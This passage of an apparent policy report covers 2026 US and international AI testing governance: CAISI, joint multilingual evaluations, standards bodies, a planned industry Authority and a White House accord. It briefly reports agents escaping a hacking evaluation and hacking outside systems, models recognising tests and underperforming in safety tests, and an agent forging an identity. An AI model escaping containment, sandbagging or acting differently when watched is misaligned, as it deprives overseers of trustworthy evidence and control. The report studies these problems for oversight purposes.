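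The government therefore changed who could use a frontier model, and when. This is strong evidence that Washington can hold back a model, but weak evidence that a testing agreement can, because the government acted after Anthropic had made the models available and its power came from export law, not the agreement. It is not publicly known whether a CAISI evaluation prompted the directive. Outsiders also cannot check "significant progress" as they could a test result, because the phrase refers to no threshold or score.

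The June order bans mandatory licensing, but the ban limits only what the order's own testing section authorises, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A developer can therefore take part in a voluntary review and still face a compulsory order from the same government.

In the two-developer game, the directive raised the penalty for an unsafe release above zero. But no published rule tied the penalty to a particular finding, so a developer could not know in advance what would trigger it. Other companies might respond by sharing their models earlier, to learn of objections before launch, or by sharing less, for fear of supplying the evidence for a ban. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects industry's compliance with the order.

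Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI was not formally required to comply, but it had just seen what happened to its main rival and would have had reason to treat this as more than a request.

Anthropic concluded from the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

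### Money, staff and legal footing

CAISI has lacked stable leadership and funding for most of its existence. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of its predecessor, announced her departure in February 2025, when staff feared layoffs and NIST had no permanent head, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

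By October the administration had renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on AI systems. Without published findings, outsiders cannot trace changes in a model to a government test, the way Casper and his co-authors traced changes to other evaluations.

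The center still publishes some guidance. On 16 October it released ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, for handling incidents while companies train or evaluate AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the practices, which include routing an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, building ways to shut agents down quickly and assuming that agents will often find and exploit configuration errors. Companies had made this kind of error in the tests that went wrong earlier in the year, so this guidance came more from accidents than from the center's own measurements.

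The center's independence is also in doubt. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, because closer access to decision makers also makes an office easier for them to influence.

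A statute would protect the center better than presidential favour. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, to establish the center in law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

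Such a law would stop a president from abolishing the center by decree, but Congress would still have to fund it each year. The law also wouldn't give the center a right to see anyone's model. Any bill that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapses in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the unanimous committee vote suggests that the idea could survive the change of majority.

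The June order does not solve the capacity problem either. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the technical work, including the benchmarks, will receive.

The arrangement probably holds together mainly because developers benefit from it. Officials can test a model against classified knowledge of real threats and warn a company about an objection before launch. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testing organisations lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

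This need could weaken. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press report what role is left for government testing if the largest companies build their own systems and hire outside evaluators. The embedded evaluators of late 2026 see training records, internal monitoring and other material that the center's agreements do not clearly cover. If officials came to treat that work as a substitute for government testing, it would displace government testing without any change in the law.

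### The British institute

Britain's institute, founded in November 2023, also relies on developers to grant it access. No act of Parliament created it or requires companies to submit models. It evaluates models before and after release and publishes some of its findings, but developers decide what to do about them.

Like CAISI, the British institute survived a change of government and then lost the word "safety" from its name as ministers and officials put more weight on security. But it has much more money and capacity. The Associated Press's ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, so even Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have raised the American center's budget only slightly above that. A well-staffed institute is more useful to developers and harder for them to ignore, but a developer could still withdraw from either institute without breaking a law.

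### Should testing stay voluntary?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, would keep the June order's voluntary framework but change who checks the government's work. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She also objects that no public criteria determine who qualifies as a trusted partner and so gets early access to the most advanced models.

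Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as outside assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. Because those contracts restrict other work, the centers do not depend on fees from AI developers. They also have secure facilities and cleared staff. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

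The proposal deals well with dependence on developers, the main weakness of private evaluators, but does less about dependence on the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose who assesses its own agency's work. The extra step would also take time, and a 30-day limit leaves little to spare. Liu thinks the delay is manageable because the centers already work for the department.

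Her reforms would make the government's judgement of a model more reliable but would not require anyone to act on it. Defenders of voluntary testing consider that acceptable. Jason Oxman, who heads the Information Technology Industry Council, told CIO Dive that the United States leads when it promotes innovation and security through voluntary frameworks instead of regulation. Trump had said he rejected the May draft because the country needed to stay ahead of China.

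A better argument for waiting is that the tests are still immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way. A law that locked in today's methods could require companies to pass tests that overlook the danger. Voluntary agreements are easier to revise, and developers may share more with officials who cannot punish them.

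Testing by agreement leaves coverage patchy, and companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do not take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short.

The treatment of Fable 5 further weakens the case for voluntary testing, because that case assumes developers are free to release models when no law requires testing. In June 2026, the government could restrict a model through export controls even though it had no published test that a company could fail. A statute could replace that discretion with known thresholds, deadlines and a right of appeal, and leave the test methods to guidance that officials can update.

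Some of the companies under agreement accept this. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Such support fits the theory that companies with strong testing programmes come to accept a law based on them, but it also fits the suspicion that large developers like rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford.

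A mandate would put far more pressure on the government's capacity to test models. Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill in November that would require NSA reviews, but it would let a developer release its model without a completed review if the government missed the deadline. With too few testers, the government could miss many deadlines.

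## How test methods become technical standards

A law that requires testing has to define what counts as a test. Legislators seldom write that definition themselves and often borrow it from a technical standard. Such a standard can begin as one team's script for asking a model questions and scoring the answers. Other teams run the script, work out why their results differ and correct it. They publish what they have learned as guidance, and a standards body turns the guidance into a formal standard. The method becomes binding only when a contract or a law cites that standard.

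By late 2026 the government institutes that test AI had got as far as publishing guidance.

### Three joint tests

Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network ran three joint tests in its first year. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the tests were meant to refine the members' testing practices, so the models' scores mattered less than the reasons they differed.

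| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Singapore, UK and US, with advice from other members | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and UK | The same nine |
| Models in the main tests | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models in tests of fraud and data leaks, two more in hacking tests |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual questions | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
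| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, in the tests of fraud and data leaks |

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that three institutes measured different accuracies for the same model on the easiest test, a set of grade-school math word problems called GSM8K. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples. Singapore still measured an accuracy of 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%.

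The teams exchanged their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. A model that solves a problem but runs out of room before stating the answer gets no credit. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

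Fixing bugs did not bring the teams' results into agreement on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The American team spent time improving its prompts, gave detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. The other two teams gave basic instructions. The same model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean test and 73.3 in the British test. With a hypothetical pass mark of 80, it would have passed only the American test, although no team had made a mistake.

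Which of these scores to use depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a determined attacker should look for its best performance, since the attacker will also work on the prompts. A company choosing a customer service tool needs to know how the model responds to ordinary instructions. The institutes concluded that testers should record such choices and agree on methods in advance.

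### When graders and countries disagree

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), examined whether models' safeguards work equally well in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and resistance to jailbreaks was weakest. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in other languages.

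An AI model also graded every answer, which is much cheaper than paying people to read thousands of them. Its verdicts differed from those of the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of those in Telugu and 10.6% of those in Mandarin. In one case, a user gave a man's name and address and asked whether a lock of his hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended legal advice. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Answers that gave a warning and then harmful help were the most common source of disagreement. The human verdicts weren't fully reliable either, since reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

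Some disagreements came from differences in national law. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything illicit, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An international standard can set the procedure for translating such a prompt and grading the answers, but the correct answer will still vary by country.

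The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents. The network published the results in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents received simulated tools, and tasks that were malicious or ambiguous, or that contained hidden instructions. The two agents behaved safely in 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The two AI graders disagreed with people more often than the grader in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

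An agent can also get a high safety score because it lacks the skill to complete harmful tasks. One agent looked safer in Farsi than in English when it handled sensitive information. The Canadian team attributed this to the agent's frequent failure to operate its tools in Farsi, which kept it from finishing harmful tasks it had started. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it. A standard that counted only completed harm would therefore give higher safety scores to agents that were worse at using their tools.

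### From exercises to guidance

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier. Members that disagree about regulation can probably agree on measurement more easily than on how much risk is acceptable.

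In February 2026 the network published eight points on which its members agreed, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods so that others can repeat it. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary use, check the quality of their results, and report each evaluation separately. They should also make the headline findings clear to non-specialists, include estimates of uncertainty with the results, and take account of different languages and cultures in testing.

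The members had not agreed on whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what testers with little money should do first, how much to publish, or how to test a whole AI system (a model together with the software around it). The agreed points do not include a limit on how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back.

The first guidance document followed in July, when the network met in Seoul. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model scores the answers. It advises third-party evaluators who use existing tests to define the ability they want to measure, explain why the chosen test measures it, and check whether the model might have seen the questions during training.

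The document is most specific on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers often adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance. If they do this with the same questions that produce the final score, they may just find prompts that suit those questions, and the score will be too high. The document therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. As a rule of thumb, an evaluator with 200 questions might use 4 to see how the model behaves, 150 to refine the prompts and the remaining 46 for the final score.

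Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record the model's version, its settings and the company that hosts it, because the same model can have different abilities depending on the host. They should check AI graders against human judgement on a sample, run each question several times, and report when a model's output mentions being tested. Several of these recommendations address problems from the joint exercises, including settings that nobody had compared and graders that were too lenient.

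The document does not require anyone to do any of this. Its recommendations use the word "should", and it provides for no auditor, certificate or penalty. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, it is precise in places but has almost no obligation or delegation.

It also leaves out much of what worries governments. It does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. The hacking evaluation that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 was a test of agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

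It is hard to say how much of the document came from joint testing. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, though the third used CAISI's version of a hacking benchmark. Yet the document builds mainly on an American draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, known as NIST AI 800-2. In a February statement, NIST (2026) said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including this draft, and promised that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests. A country can thus influence shared guidance by bringing a well-developed draft, even if it did little of the joint testing.

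### The formal route

Guidance becomes a formal international standard mainly through ISO and the IEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42. When a national body proposes a standard and enough others support it, experts from the member countries draft a text. The national bodies comment and vote on successive versions. The main draft is approved if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes two to three years.

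Safety institutes have no vote in SC 42, so their methods would normally enter through the national bodies. Companies supply many of the experts who draft the standards, which brings in practical knowledge but also gives developers a say in the tests they may later have to pass.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It specifies how an organisation should manage its work on AI, and auditors can certify companies against it, but it doesn't set a score that models must reach. The subcommittee has also been developing a series on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42119.

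The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, originally by April 2025, but they missed that date. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, opened for public comment in October 2025. The Commission's request concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so even the complete set of standards would not specify how a frontier developer should test a general-purpose model for hacking ability.

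NIST can move faster because it needs no international vote. It publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text. NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026, and the network's July guidance still linked to the initial public draft. Even the final version would be voluntary, because it is federal agency guidance. But NIST expects good evaluation practices to inform decisions about buying AI, and a government department could make them binding on its suppliers by writing them into its purchasing contracts.

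### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

Legislators can make a standard compulsory by citing it in legislation. A statute might require developers to test models for cyber risk according to a numbered standard, and a developer that used another method would break the law. American states and cities do this when they adopt the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes. Harmonised guidelines for testing drugs have gained force in a similar way.

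A law that refers to a technical standard must cite either a particular edition or whichever edition is current. Citing a particular edition keeps the legislature in control, but it could commit developers to tests that no longer reveal anything. Citing the current edition keeps the test up to date, but it lets a private committee change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament. Both problems would be worse for AI than for wiring because AI test methods change quickly.

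European law often uses a milder method, called presumption of conformity. The law states only general requirements, such as an adequate level of accuracy. CEN and CENELEC write a standard that describes one way to meet them, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

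Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems. One follows the standard and can show an inspector its test records. The other uses its own method, which may be just as good, but it has to persuade the inspector of that. Although the standard is voluntary, most companies will follow it because doing so is cheaper and less risky. Whoever writes the standard therefore strongly influences how companies comply with the law.

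Developers of general-purpose models have no such standard to follow, so the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice to spell out their duties. Following the code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity. According to the network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test measures what it is meant to measure), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the test). These properties proved hard to achieve in the joint exercises.

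### Why pass marks are hard to set

A pass mark is useful only if a model's score is stable, and the hacking tests in the third exercise show that scores can depend heavily on test conditions. British, European and Australian testers gave two models puzzles in which an agent must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden piece of text. They then changed one condition at a time. One model did markedly worse when they raised its temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, while the other hardly changed. (The closing summary by Seah and colleagues swaps the two models.) Changing the prompts or removing single tools had no significant effect, although prompts did have one in the SQuAD2.0 test of 2024. So a standard cannot simply list the settings that matter, and evaluators have to look for them in each new model.

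The tests contained faults as well. One task's instructions gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The agents might have found ways around many of these faults, but the scores may still understate what they could do.

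Even if a test works perfectly, its result depends on how many attempts the model gets. On the easier set of puzzles, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *p* at 20%, ten attempts give it a chance of 89%. An evaluator could truthfully report either figure. The higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one to a user who needs the right answer the first time.

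Small samples also make scores less precise. If a model passes about half of 156 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 8 percentage points in either direction, assuming the tasks are independent. A regulator could not reliably distinguish a model that scores 48% from one that scores 52%, yet a pass mark of 50% would fail the first and pass the second.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then remarked that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers noticed at least seven such cases in English and blamed many of them on unrealistic tools, which better design can improve. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network acknowledges in its guidance that measuring this is an unsolved problem. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam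 has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching, NPR reports. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 pointed to evidence of models underperforming in safety tests, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score so highly that the test no longer distinguishes between them. The institutes knew in 2024 that GSM8K was probably saturated, but this did no harm because they wanted to study the process of testing. If a law set a pass mark on a saturated test, every leading model would pass. Models now sometimes reach top scores on new benchmarks within months, well before SC 42 could finish a standard based on them.

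Even a sound test score may be a poor guide to real use, because people use models through products that add search, memory, other software and sometimes other agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should test these systems, not only the models inside them. But every addition brings new sources of variation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus across countries that current evaluations fall short.

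Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, still counts test results among the best available evidence on the safety of AI models. If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, that proves it can do so, at least under those conditions. It is much harder to prove from a failed attempt that a model lacks an ability, and a pass mark for safety usually depends on such proof.

### Fixing the procedure first

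Supporters of early standards could reply that a standard can specify how evaluators test and report without setting a pass mark. A rule that evaluators must tune their prompts on one set of questions and score the model on another remains useful when the questions change. A requirement to publish the number of attempts also remains useful, because it would let readers see whether a score of 89% came from one try or ten.

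The GSM8K test supports this argument, because the three institutes brought their scores close together by agreeing on procedure. Every item on the network's February 2026 list is also about procedure. AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard that SecureBio used to document its shortened review of Astra, covers working conditions and conflicts of interest but does not address the acceptable level of risk.

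Agreement on procedure will not come automatically. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* treats good reporting as a precondition for oversight. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material such as biological test questions and successful jailbreaks. Developers and evaluators will often disagree about what to withhold. The Evals-consensus project is trying to settle such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses.

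Evaluators also need enough time to follow a procedural standard, which they cannot secure on their own. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. They may therefore have to choose between repeating their tests and reading the transcripts, though the network's guidance recommends both. A contract or a law could guarantee them enough time to do both.

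The more serious objection is that a developer could follow the procedure, report an alarming result and release the model anyway. A legislature could address this by making the procedure compulsory and letting a regulator act on the results case by case. Fixed thresholds could come later, where the science allows. The regulator would have to judge imperfect evidence, but it would know how the evaluators had produced it.

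## Industry self-regulation and the White House accord

An industry can make a testing procedure compulsory by setting up a self-regulatory organisation, which makes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set one up for frontier AI. They were also among the six companies that signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. Either arrangement is binding only if companies that ignore it face consequences.

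### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body. Under his plan, as described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for deployment in the United States. Hassabis based the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

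OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

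李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports, citing The Information, that the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. A reporting rule could set, for example, how soon a developer must tell others that an agent has left its test environment, which OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves in July 2026.

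The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government's testing center, had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and they wanted to supplement its existing tests. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work. Membership was also undecided, though the planners did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to be in the first round. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, but its enforcement powers were unknown, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

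The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. If they took these posts, people with long experience of testing would help write the industry's standards. Peter Haas expected expert communities to gain lasting influence in this way. But METR might then need a certificate from a body that Barnes advises.

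### Why the version with federal oversight stalled

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role. In July the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

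The two explanations are compatible, since the executives' opposition may have reduced support for the order among officials. Zuckerberg objected to more than federal involvement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he rejected any industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products.

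The companies asked for federal oversight, failed to get it and continued without it. This fits Lyon's model, in which voluntary agreements appear because compulsory measures lack political support, and does not look like an attempt to stop a law by inventing a private body. The Authority could still weaken the demand for a law later if legislators came to believe that the industry had dealt with the problem.

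Accounts conflict on whether the Authority had launched by December 2026. Reports traceable to people involved describe it as a plan, with a launch hoped for by the end of the year or early in 2027. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to lead it, but some of the other candidates had not heard from them when The Information published its story. No charter, list of members or first standard seems to have been published, so it is safest to treat the Authority as planned.

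### What makes FINRA's rules bind

FINRA is a private organisation funded by brokers, but its rules are binding because Congress made membership compulsory. Under the Securities Exchange Act, nearly all brokers who deal with the public must belong to a registered securities association, and for most of them FINRA is the only one available.

FINRA can inspect its members' records and compel their staff to testify. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and it can bar individuals from the industry. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect a fine, but brokers usually pay because FINRA can shut them out of the industry if they refuse.

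The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit rule changes to the SEC, and most need the agency's approval before they take effect. A broker that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm without first giving the SEC a chance to review the decision. A private body with this much power over its members may therefore need a public supervisor to be lawful.

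| What makes the rules bind | FINRA | Planned Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes, by statute | No |
| Power to demand records and testimony | Yes | Unknown |
| Fines | Yes | Undecided |
| Expulsion that ends a member's business | Yes, subject to SEC review | No; the developer could keep selling |
| Federal approval of rules | Yes, for most changes | No |
| Appeal to a public body | Yes, to the SEC and then the courts | None reported |

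The Authority could write the power to impose fines into a membership contract. But a developer that could leave freely would pay a fine only if leaving cost it more. Suppose the Authority fined a developer $50 million for hiding a serious incident, and membership was worth $10 million a year to the company in sales and reputation. The company might well resign and keep selling the same model, whereas a broker who resigned to avoid a fine would lose the right to trade.

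In the two-developer game, a developer can resign instead of paying a fine, so the penalty for releasing an unsafe model cannot exceed what membership is worth to it. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty had to exceed 4 before both developers would delay. If membership is worth only 3 to a developer, the expected penalty is at most 1.5, however large the fine, and one developer still releases while the other waits.

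Customers could make leaving harder, for instance if hospitals, insurers or government departments bought models only from members. Hassabis's proposal would have made it much harder still by eventually requiring developers to participate before they could deploy their models. The private version lacks this requirement, and an executive order might not have been enough to impose it, since FINRA's compulsory membership rests on an act of Congress.

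Even a faithful copy of FINRA would face problems FINRA does not. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, three former officials and technology specialists point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. FINRA also has established records to inspect, such as trades and customer accounts, while the science of measuring frontier models is still unsettled.

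### The accord, clause by clause

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord on his social network as a page of text and a page of signatures. The table follows the text from beginning to end.

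| Clause | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Each company is responsible for building its technology safely and earning the trust of customers and the public | What counts as safe |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result would stop a release |
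| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that someone fixes the problems | Whether the team can overrule managers |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, who chooses the auditor, what access it gets and who reads the report |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | What the directors must do about a serious finding |
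| Meetings | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Deadlines, voting and who else may attend |
| Codification | Accept that the measures might later become law | When, and on whose initiative |
| Closing commitment | Adopt the controls and audits whether or not they become law | What follows if a company does not |

The accord's clause on controls is the most specific about risks. It mentions hacking because of that year's accidents, which by then included a fourth case at Anthropic and an incident at Meta. The accord's list of dangers came partly from tests that had gone wrong, but the accord does not include a testing method.

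The two internal layers would help most when staff notice a problem and managers want to carry on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, a direct line from the checking team to independent directors could have made a difference, depending on how the directors responded, which the accord leaves to them.

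Of the accord's commitments, the promise of an external auditor relies least on a company's own word, but the accord sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. National Law Review calls these omissions understandable in a short voluntary agreement but also the agreement's main weakness. A company can choose and pay its own auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

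The accord's line on codification reads, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This allows for a law but commits nobody to supporting one. It sets no date for legislation and names no event, such as a failed audit, that would trigger it. Two people at the meeting drew opposite conclusions from the text as a whole. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

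In their final commitment, the companies described the controls and audits as critical to developing the technology safely, whether or not legislation made them mandatory, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. This wording is firmer than the rest. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, counts 308 words in the document and notes that its demands use "should" throughout.

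AI Central also argues that the signatories promised nothing new, because every leading developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, the accord is shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. But in December the signatories reportedly accepted deadlines for hiring auditors, which suggests that at least some of them had work left to do. Zuckerberg's signature still suggests that the agreement is modest, because he had opposed industry-wide coordination and, after signing, called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

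Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Trump mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but did not name its members or specify its powers.

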